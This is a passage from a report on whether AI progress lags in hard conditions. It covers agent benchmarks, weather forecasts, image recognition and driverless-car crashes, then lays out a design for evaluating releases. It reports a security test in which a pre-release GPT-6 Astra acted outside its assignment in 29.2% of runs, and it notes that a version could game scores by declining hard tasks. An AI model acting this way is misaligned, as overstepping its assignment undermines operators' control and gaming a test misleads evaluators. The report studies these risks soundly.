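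The token budget may explain some of the decline. Each run was limited to 120,000 input tokens, and longer tasks are more likely to reach that limit. McFadyen and colleagues, who allowed many times more, found that models, especially newer ones, can score well below their potential on a small budget. A fixed budget could therefore make progress on long tasks look slower than it is, which would appear as a lag in the lower tail.

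Khanal and colleagues also propose a measure that has the same problem as outcome consistency. They divide the variance of results on tasks longer than half an hour by the variance on shorter ones. The four strongest models had ratios between 2.4 and 2.6, and the weakest had 0.26. Khanal and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability and advise choosing models that combine it with a high success rate on long tasks.

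But the variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so the success rates alone nearly determine the ratio of variance on longer tasks to variance on shorter ones. For Qwen3 32B, which succeeded on 72.7% of the shorter tasks and 48.8% of the longer ones, this formula gives 1.26, the same as the reported figure. For MiniMax M2.5, the model with the highest ratio, it gives 2.4 against a reported 2.6. If MiniMax raised its success rate on long tasks from 83% to the 94% it reaches on short ones, its ratio would fall to about 1, and anyone following the advice would rate it lower even though it had improved.

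The more useful finding is that the notepad, meant to help agents keep track of long tasks, helped none of the ten models on those tasks.

### Where newer or stronger models did worse

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues argued that scaling up language models had not made their answers fully trustworthy at any level of difficulty. Larger models still failed on some items that people find easy. They were also less likely than their predecessors to decline a question, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer.

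The models in that paper are now several generations old, and its title overstates what has happened since. In the UK study, newer generations solved more tasks on every benchmark and did so more consistently on five of the six. The paper's observation about easy items has held up better. The four strongest models that Khanal and colleagues tested still failed 5 to 7% of the time on tasks that take a person no more than five minutes.

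*Two Truths and A Lie* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison of model generations on a systems engineering task. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, each made 100 attempts to find the flaws in 13 written requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. Three reviewers, two with decades of experience, had judged the same requirements against nine criteria and found about 30 flaws.

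Claude Opus 4.7, the newest Anthropic model in the comparison, found a median of 33% of the flaws. Its worst run found 13% and its best found 50%. The best Anthropic model, apparently an older one, found a median of 47%. Shefa and colleagues conclude that progress between generations was not steady and that engineers can't assume a newer model is better at this job.

Results ranged widely across runs of the same task, from 13% to 50%. More worryingly, models almost always failed to identify unnecessary or incorrect requirements, which take engineering judgement to recognise. Pooling repeated reviews would recover flaws that a model finds only some of the time, but it would help little with these. With 100 runs per model, the researchers could estimate a success rate for every flaw and see which ones each generation became better or worse at finding. The evidence is narrow, though, because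 the main comparison uses one list of 13 requirements and a single plain prompt.

Greater capability makes some failures more common. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra acted outside the scope of its assignment in 29.2% of runs of a security test. The older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. All runs were simulated, and OpenAI's safeguards against cybersecurity misuse were switched off for Astra.

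This test compares two models at one moment, over repeated runs. Its result is the opposite of the compliance results at Princeton, where newer models broke fewer rules. The Princeton tasks gave agents an airline's booking tools, and even a weak model can break a rule with those by issuing the wrong refund. The actions in the institute's test took considerable skill, so a weaker model may have tried them and failed. Counting only completed actions would then make it look better behaved than it was. To tell whether Astra was more inclined to exceed its instructions or just better at it, testers would also have to count attempts.

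## Evidence from image recognition, weather forecasting and driving

In the UK study of newer models on harder tasks, the models' own scores determined which tasks counted as hard. The evidence from image recognition, weather forecasting and driving mostly avoids this problem. The country where someone took a photograph, the record temperature for a place and month, and the light at the time of a crash don't depend on how any AI system performs. A condition therefore can't count as hard just because one system happened to perform badly in it.

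### Object recognition across world regions

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 image-recognition models on two collections of photographs of household objects, DollarStreet (38,000 photographs from 54 countries) and GeoDE (61,000 from six world regions). Households took and labelled the photographs themselves.

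Richards and colleagues ordered the models by accuracy on ImageNet, the standard benchmark. For each extra point on ImageNet, accuracy rose by an average of 1.44 points on three common robustness tests, such as recognising sketches, but by only 0.53 points on DollarStreet. On DollarStreet, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European photographs as for African ones, and the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. The best CLIP model, which learns from captioned images, had a gap of 17.0 points on DollarStreet and 6.5 points on GeoDE. On GeoDE, accuracy for the two regions improved at similar rates, and a higher ImageNet score did not predict a smaller gap.

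The tripling is less alarming than it sounds because most of the widening happened between the very weakest models and the ResNets, an older family of models. If the gap tripled to about 17 points, it started below 6, and the ResNets already averaged 14.5. The weakest models probably recognised too few DollarStreet objects in any region to show a large gap. When accuracy starts that low, equal gains in log-odds widen the gap in percentage points. For example, if the odds of a correct answer rise fivefold in both regions, accuracies of 8% and 4% become 30% and 17%.

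More representative data narrowed the gap between regions, but larger models and training sets did not. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of one model on a separate set of DollarStreet photographs. Its accuracy on DollarStreet rose from 23% to 77%, and the gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. On GeoDE, which was not used in the retraining, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. This suggests that much of the gap came from what the model had learned, rather than from African photographs being harder to recognise.

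As models improved, accuracy on African photographs lagged in percentage points on DollarStreet but not on GeoDE. The models are ordered by benchmark accuracy instead of release date, so the DollarStreet result only approximates a lag over time. The newest models date from 2023, so the results don't describe current ones.

### Why scoring only the extremes misleads

A physics-based weather model uses physical laws to calculate how the atmosphere will change. An AI model learns these changes from decades of past weather, which contain few or no examples of record-breaking events. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhongwei Zhang and others found that AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild compared with physics-based models, especially for heat.

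They scored the forecasts only where and when a record occurred. Unlike the country of a photograph, a record can't be known until the event is over. Selecting cases by their outcome favours models that often predict extremes, because the scoring leaves out their false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose a certain weather pattern brings a high of 30°C nine times out of ten and 40°C otherwise, and the local record is 38°C. The table compares three forecasts, each issued every time the pattern occurs.

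| Forecast | Error on record days only | Threshold-weighted score, all days |
|---|---|---|
| 40°C | 0 | 1.8 |
| 31°C (the average) | 9 | 0.2 |
| 30°C with 90% probability, 40°C with 10% | 8.1 | 0.18 |

The forecast of 40°C is wrong nine times out of ten but has no error on record days. The last column ranks the forecasts sensibly because it includes every day and penalises false alarms. It uses the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score,

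twCRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz, with z running upwards from the threshold t,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature of z or less, y is the actual temperature, and 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and on average no forecast can beat the true probabilities. Here t is 38°C. The middle column applies the same formula to all temperatures, which for a single-number forecast gives the ordinary absolute error. Without a threshold, the score also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels.

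### AI and physics-based forecasts of extremes

Many weather models forecast a single number instead of probabilities. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converted each number into a distribution, based on the weather that followed higher and lower forecasts. The only constraint was that a higher forecast could not imply lower values. A model that always predicts three degrees too low is not penalized under this method, so the score measures how much information a forecast contains rather than whether its number is right.

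Biegert and colleagues compared three AI models with HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European weather centre ECMWF, on weather from 2020. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, beat HRES on record-breaking weather for every variable, type of record and forecast length. The ranking of the models hardly changed between ordinary weather and extremes, so the AI models had no special weakness on extremes. But the researchers fitted the conversion to the same data they scored, so the results describe potential skill. The raw forecasts may still contain too few extremes.

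In a companion paper, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied several scores to the same forecasts for 2022 and found that the rankings changed with the score. In ordinary weather, HRES was marginally best one day ahead, and the AI model Aurora had the most accurate temperature forecasts at longer range. On record days alone, HRES generally had the smallest squared error for heat, cold and wind. Under a threshold-weighted squared error, it did much worse than every AI model at longer range. Under the score from the earlier paper, neither HRES nor the AI models did consistently better.

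The table explains the disagreement. It gives the numbers of misses and false alarms per 100 heat records that occurred, calculated from the reported rates.

| Model | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 |

Developers usually train AI weather models to minimise squared or absolute error, which rewards forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes, like the 31°C above. Such forecasts rarely reach a record. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather and forecasts records more often, including many that never happen. It correctly forecasts 26 more records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms. A city that acts on the raw forecasts should therefore prefer HRES if a missed heatwave harms it more than about 3.3 false alarms would. The threshold-weighted squared error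 weights the two mistakes the other way, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss.

An ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same day, avoids the conversion problem because the share of its forecasts that predict a record gives the record's probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on heat over land in 2022. In forecasts made three days ahead, the better AI model, WeatherNext 2, reduced the error in the forecast probabilities by about as much for records (24%) as for temperatures above the 90th percentile (23%).

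Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, an AI model. A standard statistical correction reduced ECMWF's figure to 9–16%, but its probabilities for records were still less accurate than those of either AI model.

Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of storms from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Qiang Sun and others considered a harder case, storms unlike those in the training data, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau,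 Renard and colleagues count Sun's study among the evaluations that exposed substantial shortcomings, but note that much of the evidence comes from models that issue a single forecast.

Chalumeau and colleagues' own test used ensembles. WeatherNext 2 (which they call FGN, its technical name) predicted a storm's location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. Its overall advantage was larger near cyclones than across the globe. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, while ECMWF's average error in peak wind stayed within 10%. An emergency planner using WeatherNext 2 would have a better idea of where a storm was going but could still underestimate the damage. The test included only storms that formed, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms.

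These studies all measure gaps at a single point in time, and none tests successive releases of one AI model on the same kinds of extreme. Pangu-Weather, published in 2023, missed 94% of cold records, while Aurora, published in 2025, missed 65% and HRES missed 49%. Aurora's lower rate hints at progress, but different developers built the two AI models, so the difference between them doesn't establish a trend.

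### Crashes of automated cars

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) matched each of 548 crashes of automated cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars that had the same or a similar location, day of the week and time of day. The odds that a crash had happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the automated cars (95% interval 2.6 to 10.8). The odds ratio was 1.99 (1.4 to 2.8) for turning and 0.34 (0.2 to 0.6) for rain.

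Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret these ratios as differences in the chance of a crash, but every case in the comparison is a crash. For example, people might have 100 crashes over some distance, five of them at dawn or dusk, while automated cars driving the same distance in the same conditions have 20, four of them at dawn or dusk. The odds ratio would be (4/16)/(5/95), or 4.75, even though the automated cars had 20% fewer crashes at dawn or dusk and 83% fewer at other times. Dawn and dusk would be a weak spot relative to the rest of the automated cars' driving, but the cars would still crash less often than people at those times.

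The dawn and dusk estimate is also fragile. Before matching, only 3.5% of the crashes in the wider collection of automated and driver-assisted cars happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the crashes of human-driven cars. Matching on time of day removes much of the variation in light, so the estimate may depend on a small number of crashes. The collection also included crashes in which a person was driving the automated car.

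Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared federal reports on driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of the driverless crashes, at 0.23 to 0.46 times their share of the human ones. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. The lower share of turning crashes doesn't directly contradict the earlier result for turning, because Jang looked at one kind of turning crash and counted only driverless operation. A language model classified the crash reports, and Jang could not fully check its accuracy on turning crashes. These figures again compare shares of crashes, so they can't show how often driverless cars crash.

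Few operators publish the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, does. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses this mileage to compare Waymo's cars independently with human drivers in the same areas and years. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. The table combines its results with those in the institute's announcement, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

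| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All crashes serious enough to report to police | 68% lower |
| Crashes with an injury | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |
| Waymo car hits another from behind | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind | 40% lower |

The reduction in collisions is smallest where the other driver has most control. A peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million Waymo miles, which Jang summarises, found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where much of the difficult turning takes place.

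The overall figure comes from 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. According to Collision Repair Mag, the Austin figure covers only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance, which is too few to draw much from the Austin result.

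To find out whether an automated car is weaker in darkness or rain, an evaluator needs the miles driven in those conditions as well as the crashes. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human crashes happened in the dark. This could mean that Waymo's advantage is smaller at night, or that its taxis do more of their driving then. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) reports that 62% of its 1,477 automated-car crashes happened in daylight and 81% in clear weather, but it too doesn't give the miles driven in each condition.

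Operators also choose where their cars drive. Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study period, and half of their crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes. The results can't show how the cars would perform on roads they avoided. An operator's crash rate could rise because it expanded into harder areas, even if the software had improved everywhere, or fall because it withdrew from a difficult district, without any improvement in the software. The areas and the amount of driving have both changed quickly. Waymo's cars had driven 171 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), more than three times the distance in the institute's comparison.

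The driving data therefore show an uneven advantage over human drivers at a single point in time, and they give no evidence for or against a lag. An earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, put Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes 55% below the human rate. The later figure of 68% is not directly comparable because it uses a different human benchmark and a different mix of cities. Testing for a lag would require an operator to publish crashes and miles by light, weather and road type for successive software versions in a fixed area.

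## Designing an evaluation of the lower tail

Few of the studies described so far could have measured a lower-tail lag, because the researchers set out to answer other questions. An evaluator who wants to measure one has to settle most of the design before the first run. The steps, in order, are:

1. Name the use and the loss that matters.
2. List the conditions and strata.
3. Fix the level τ, the scale and the smallest lag worth detecting.
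4. Choose the numbers of conditions and runs.
5. Run the old and new versions on the same conditions with the same scaffold (the prompts, tools and retry rules around the model).
6. Analyse the results as planned.
7. Report them, whichever way they turn out.

This section uses an invented example throughout. A software company has an agent that repairs broken builds overnight (a build turns source code into a working program) and must decide whether to replace the agent with a new version.

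### From the loss to the margin

Each successful repair saves an engineer 55 minutes, and each failed one takes 45 minutes to clear up. The agent is therefore worth running in a given condition only if it succeeds at least 45% of the time. The time lost is proportional to the number of failures, so percentage points are the right scale. Some failures are much worse, such as deleting other people's work. The company counts these separately and sets a fixed limit on them, much as Rabanser and colleagues treat any worsening in safety as a hard constraint.

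The company then lists its conditions, each of which combines a kind of fault with a kind of code. It takes common conditions from build records, and rare ones that a random sample would probably miss from engineers' incident reports. The resulting strata include recent Python code, old C++ code with few tests, and faults that appear only intermittently. The company weights each stratum by its share of real use. *CASPER* (2026), on testing updates to software built on language models, cites an argument for comparing versions by groups of this kind, because one changed answer is too small a unit for spotting a deterioration and an overall score is too coarse. The company dates the list and moves nothing between strata once results arrive.

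The company can manage without the agent in a tenth of conditions, so it chooses τ = 0.1. If it switches the agent off in the tenth where the agent does worst, Q(0.1) is about the lowest success rate that remains. The old version's Q(0.1) is 50%, and a fall of 5 points would take it to break-even, so the company sets a margin of 5 points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines a margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, fixed before the evaluator sees the data. The company also decides that it would change its development plans if the tenth percentile's gain lags the median's by at least 5 points.

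### How many conditions

An evaluator can read a confidence interval for a quantile directly from the sorted results. The number of sampled conditions at or below the true tenth percentile follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.1. With 50 conditions, this number is between 2 and 10 about 96% of the time. The interval from the 2nd lowest value to the 11th lowest therefore contains the true tenth percentile with about 96% confidence.

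| Conditions | Interval for the tenth percentile (rank from the bottom) | The same ranks as shares of the sample | Smallest workable margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2nd to 11th | 4% to 22% | 10.5 |
| 100 | 5th to 17th | 5% to 17% | 7.4 |
| 400 | 29th to 53rd | 7% to 13% | 3.7 |
| 1,600 | 137th to 185th | 9% to 12% | 1.9 |

The last column gives the margin at which a test has an 80% chance of showing that a new version with an unchanged tail is not worse by more than that margin. The calculation assumes that success rates are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 20 points, that testers know them exactly, and that 73% of the conditions in the old version's worst tenth are also in the new version's worst tenth. Noise from a small number of runs makes all the margins larger. Halving the margin takes four times as many conditions. A lag is about as hard to measure as a change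 in the tenth percentile.

Lehmann and Paromau list the smallest samples for which such an interval exists at 95% confidence: 29 for the tenth percentile, 59 for the fifth and 299 for the first. With 29 conditions, the interval runs from the lowest value to the ninth lowest, nearly a third of the way up the ranking.

They also simulated small samples by drawing 10 to 50 results from collections of up to 1,000 training runs. With 10 results, only the intervals for quantiles near the middle contained the true value as often as their stated confidence level. With 50, the intervals in the tails came close to that level too. A bootstrap that extrapolates into the tail gave intervals even where the sample was too small for the standard methods, but their coverage could drop to about 85%. For samples of up to 25, they suggest 90% confidence because 95% intervals get too wide. In a simulated distribution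 with a long lower tail, the intervals were widest at the low quantiles. Success rates often have this shape, since a good system does well in most conditions. Each result in these simulations was the score of a whole trained model, which is much less noisy than a success rate from five runs. An evaluator of agents should therefore plan for more conditions than these simulations indicate.

### How many runs

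Suppose the company can afford 2,000 runs of each version. The table compares two ways to spend them.

| | 400 conditions, 5 runs each | 100 conditions, 20 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one condition's success rate, if the true rate is 50% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Interval for the tenth percentile, as shares of the sample | 7% to 13% | 5% to 17% |
| Observed average of the worst tenth, if every true rate is 80% | 47% | 63% |
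| Standard error of the mean (true rates average 75%, standard deviation 20 points) | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |

Testing more conditions gives a better estimate of where the tail of the whole distribution lies and leaves room for rare strata. Running each condition more times helps identify which ones are weak and reduces the distortion of the tail. Because its decision concerns the whole distribution, the company chooses 400 conditions and corrects for the noise with a hierarchical model. It confirms the worst conditions with fresh runs before any engineer works on them.

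The balance changes when conditions are expensive to prepare. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per condition that gives the most precise mean for a given cost:

R = √( (W / V) × (C / G) ),

where W is the average of p(1 − p) over conditions, V is the variance of the true rates, C is the cost of preparing a condition and G is the cost of a run. With the figures in the last row of the table, W/V is about 3.7. Five runs are then best if preparing a condition costs as much as 7 runs, and 20 are best if it costs as much as 108. On their own programming problems, which models mostly either always or never solved, five runs were best only if a problem cost as much as 88 runs. An evaluator of the lower tail should lean towards more runs than the formula gives, because noise biases the tenth percentile but not the mean.

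Spare runs can also be used for new questions or different prompt wordings, as well as for repeating the same prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits a budget among all three. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72% of the variance. For that test, the paper recommends adding questions until none are left and then varying the wording.

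### Covering the range of difficulty

Four hundred conditions are of little use if nearly all are easy. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a benchmark by how its items are spread along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. Sun, Yu and colleagues estimated each item's difficulty with an item-response model, using results from at least 12 AI models, and calculated two diagnostics.

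One measure of a benchmark's mismatch with real use is the distance between its difficulty distribution and a target distribution. This is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other, where each movement is the share of items moved times the change in their difficulty. If 40% of a benchmark's items have difficulty 0.2 where the target has 0.7, and the rest match, the distance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The distance limits how far the average gain on the benchmark can be from the average gain in real use. Suppose a new version's gain shrinks steadily from 20 points at difficulty 0 to zero at difficulty 1. The benchmark then overstates the average gain by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.

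The other diagnostic is the largest gap between neighbouring items on the difficulty scale. Sun and colleagues prove that if an improvement is confined to a range of difficulty no wider than this gap, in the worst case no test can detect it better than chance, however many times the evaluator runs each item.

One study compared 25 benchmarks against a target of evenly spread difficulty. The distance from that target was at least 0.10 for ten benchmarks, and the largest gap was at least 0.10 for eight.

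| Benchmark | Items | Distance from an even spread | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| SWE-bench-Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |

ScienceQA is a hundred times the size of AMC23 and has no large gaps, but it is less evenly spread. Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread only as a default for evaluators who have no information about where differences will occur. An evaluator with a specific use in mind should base the target spread on that use.

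Neither diagnostic shows whether conditions harder than the hardest item are missing, because Sun and colleagues rescale difficulty for each benchmark separately. Their scale also summarises difficulty across many models. If one system fails on old C++ code that the others handle well, those conditions won't appear at the hard end. The company should therefore check the hard end of each stratum as well as that of the overall scale.

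To fill gaps in the difficulty scale, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items to a chosen difficulty. They tested the rewritten items on the same AI models to place them on the scale, and human experts checked the selected items. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

### Perturbed, private and anchor conditions

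Testers can also make an ordinary task harder with tool faults, changed data formats or paraphrases, as Princeton researchers did. Both versions of the system should face the same perturbations at several strengths, since mild ones may leave every success rate near its maximum. Perturbed copies of one task form a family of related conditions. With ten copies each of 40 tasks and a correlation of 0.3 within a task, the 400 conditions provide about as much information as 108 unrelated ones.

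Hard conditions should stay private, because a developer can train on published ones, deliberately or by collecting them from the web. Keeping them private is difficult with a hosted model, since every run sends the condition to the developer's servers. An outside evaluator needs either an agreement that the developer won't keep the data or a copy of the model to run on its own machines.

Private conditions still go out of date, so the evaluator has to replace some of them. If they all change at once, a higher score could mean either an easier test or a better system. METR, for example, changed its task suite in January 2026. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares the time horizons of seven AI systems measured on both suites. A doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so shifting the old figures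 up or down by a constant would not make the two series comparable.

The usual solution is an anchor set, a group of conditions that stays in every edition. The same paper recommends choosing common items or systems from across the earlier range of scores and from several model families. For the lower tail, the anchors should include many hard conditions, because a random 100 would contain only about ten from the worst tenth. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that an AI model can attempt every item, whereas in school testing few people can answer every question and the links between tests may depend on small, unreliable anchor sets. The company can therefore also run its old version on the new conditions while that version is available.

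Anchor conditions can leak into training data, and comparing them with fresh conditions helps detect this. Suppose the old version succeeds on 62% of anchor runs and 60% of fresh ones, while the new version succeeds on 75% and 64%. The success rate rose 13 points on the anchors but only 4 on the fresh conditions, which suggests the new version may have been trained on the anchors.

When a system becomes too capable for a test, the evaluator can add harder conditions and keep the existing ones. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes adding items to a test set only when a model falls outside the range the set covers. A search generates items that the model passes about half the time, and evaluators use a panel of reference models to place them on the existing scale. That scale comes from an item-response model that assumes no lag in log-odds, so it is suitable only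 for ordering conditions by difficulty.

### Running the comparison

The company gives both versions the same tools, time limits, token budget and grader, and alternates their runs so that a server fault affects both. If the new version will ship with a new scaffold, the company should test it with that scaffold. Also testing the new model in the old scaffold would show whether the model or the scaffold caused a difference.

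When calculating intervals, the company resamples whole conditions, or whole families of related ones. Treating all 2,000 runs as independent would be a serious mistake. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals that assumed independence were about half the correct width for predicting results on new problems, and about twice the correct width for describing the problems in the test. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard of 16 models were too close to separate.

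### A release rule with two parts

The company releases the new version only if it passes both of these tests:

- the lower limit of the 95% interval for the change in Q(0.1) is above −5 points;
- the lower limit of the 95% interval for the change in the mean is above zero.

Otherwise it keeps the old version. The table shows invented results for four candidates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Candidate | Change in mean (points) | Change in Q(0.1) (points) | Decision |
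|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 (+4 to +8) | 0 (−4 to +4) | Release |
| B | +9 (+7 to +11) | −2 (−7 to +3) | Keep the old version |
| C | +9 (+7 to +11) | −11 (−16 to −6) | Keep the old version |
| D | +1 (−1 to +3) | +6 (+2 to +10) | Keep the old version |

The rule rejects C because its tail is clearly worse. It rejects B because its tail might be more than 5 points worse, although the best estimate is 2 points worse. B might pass a larger test on fresh conditions. D helps in the hard conditions, but the company can't be sure that it helps on average. If the company would accept a better tail without a better mean, it should write that into the rule before testing.

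Many teams would release B because nobody has shown that it is worse. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) explain why this is dangerous in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. Suppose an update lowers a true score by 20 points, the tolerance is 5 points, and the standard error is 10. A rule that blocks the update only if the drop is proven to exceed the tolerance releases it 56% of the time. A rule that requires proof that any drop is within the tolerance releases it 0.08% of the time. Under the first rule, a smaller and noisier test makes a release more likely.

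In one simulation, an update had 32 strata with 512 examples each, and exactly one stratum fell by 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, just over the tolerance of 0.02. The lenient rule released the update in 99.7% of trials and the strict rule in 2.6%. Because the harm was tiny, the strict rule's low error rate is more important here than the size of the difference between the two release rates.

A company can require every stratum to pass without tightening the confidence level for each one, because an unsafe update has at least one bad stratum and is approved only if that stratum passes by chance. However, this requirement also rejects more safe updates. If a safe update has a 90% chance of passing in each of ten independent strata, it passes in all ten only 35% of the time.

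The strict rule can also be too demanding to use. Zhang, Wu and Qian tried it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a tolerance of 3 points. They kept the old network every time, even in a second experiment where further training had raised average accuracy. Their test used such a cautious bound that, with 36 examples and a 5% error rate, an update would have needed an observed gain of about 38 points on every digit, which was impossible because the old network was already about 95% accurate. They haven't shown that a language-model upgrade can pass with a realistic amount of testing.

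### Gaming and cost

A developer can get a bad candidate through a fair test by testing enough of them. In another simulation, Zhang, Wu and Qian tested 100 candidates that were all slightly too bad to release. Releasing any candidate that passed an ordinary 5% test led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of candidates cut this to 3.0%. The developer can instead choose one candidate using separate development conditions and test it once on the private set. If it fails, the next attempt needs fresh conditions.

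Small permitted losses can add up. Five releases that each lower Q(0.1) by 4 points could all pass, but together they would lower it from 50% to 30%. The company should therefore compare each release with a fixed reference version as well as with the previous one.

The company should decide how to score refusals before the evaluation starts. If it counted only attempted builds, a version could raise its success rate by declining hard ones. Counting every refusal as a failure would be too harsh in this example, since a refusal loses no time and a failed repair loses 45 minutes. Scoring each run in minutes saved or lost avoids both problems. The company also draws one stratum at random from recent builds, because a developer who knows the other strata could work only on those.

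Testing two versions with 2,000 runs each takes 4,000 hours of running time if every run takes an hour. Several methods reduce the number of runs needed. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats, and use the agreement between repeats to narrow the interval. On a programming benchmark, this narrowed the interval by a median of 31% for the same 1,100 outputs. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that stops testing an item once its estimate is precise enough. In an evaluation with 200 items and 10 runs of each, the method saved 57% to 97% of the runs across nine settings without changing the overall conclusions. It also samples more cautiously when success rates are near zero, which is useful in a lower tail.

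How many tasks an evaluation can skip depends heavily on the benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed evaluations to see how many tasks were needed to reach the same conclusion about which of two agents was better. Partial runs had to produce few wrong answers, include a fair share of tasks from every group, and leave no more than a quarter of comparisons undecided. Without that last limit, a method can look accurate by deciding only the easy comparisons. Meeting all three requirements took 15% of the tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use, 25% on τ-bench, and 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. On the related SWE-bench Lite, even 95% wasn't enough.

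Huang's question was about average success. A test that stops once it has estimated the mean precisely will often stop before it has done the same for the lower tail, so the company has to base its stopping rule on the width of the interval for Q(0.1). Model-based sampling, such as the scheme in *Prescriptive Scaling* that used about a fifth of the budget, would also need checking on a lower tail before anyone relied on it.

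### Which tail to report

A critic could object that the tenth percentile is arbitrary, and that a result at τ = 0.1 might disappear at 0.05 or 0.2. In the company's case there was a practical reason for the choice, but many evaluators won't have one. They can report several levels together with the expected shortfall. For candidate A, the invented results are:

| Measure | Old version (%) | Candidate A (%) | Change (points) |
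|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 74 | 80 | +6 |
| Median | 77 | 86 | +9 |
| Q(0.25) | 63 | 68 | +5 |
| Q(0.1) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Q(0.05) | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 25% | 49 | 49 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10% | 38 | 33 | −5 |

The tenth percentile gained 9 points less than the median, and nearby levels would show a similar lag because the gains shrink steadily towards the bottom. The expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst tenth, has fallen by 5 points, so some conditions below Q(0.1) must have got much worse. Candidate A passed the release rule, but it would have failed if the company had applied the same margin to the expected shortfall. The company plans to switch the agent off in those conditions, so the fall does it little harm. An operator who can't do that should put the expected shortfall in the rule.

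Reporting many measures gives a developer more chances to pick a flattering one, so decisions about updates should be based on measures chosen in advance. Requiring an update to pass every reported measure is also legitimate, but more good updates would fail.

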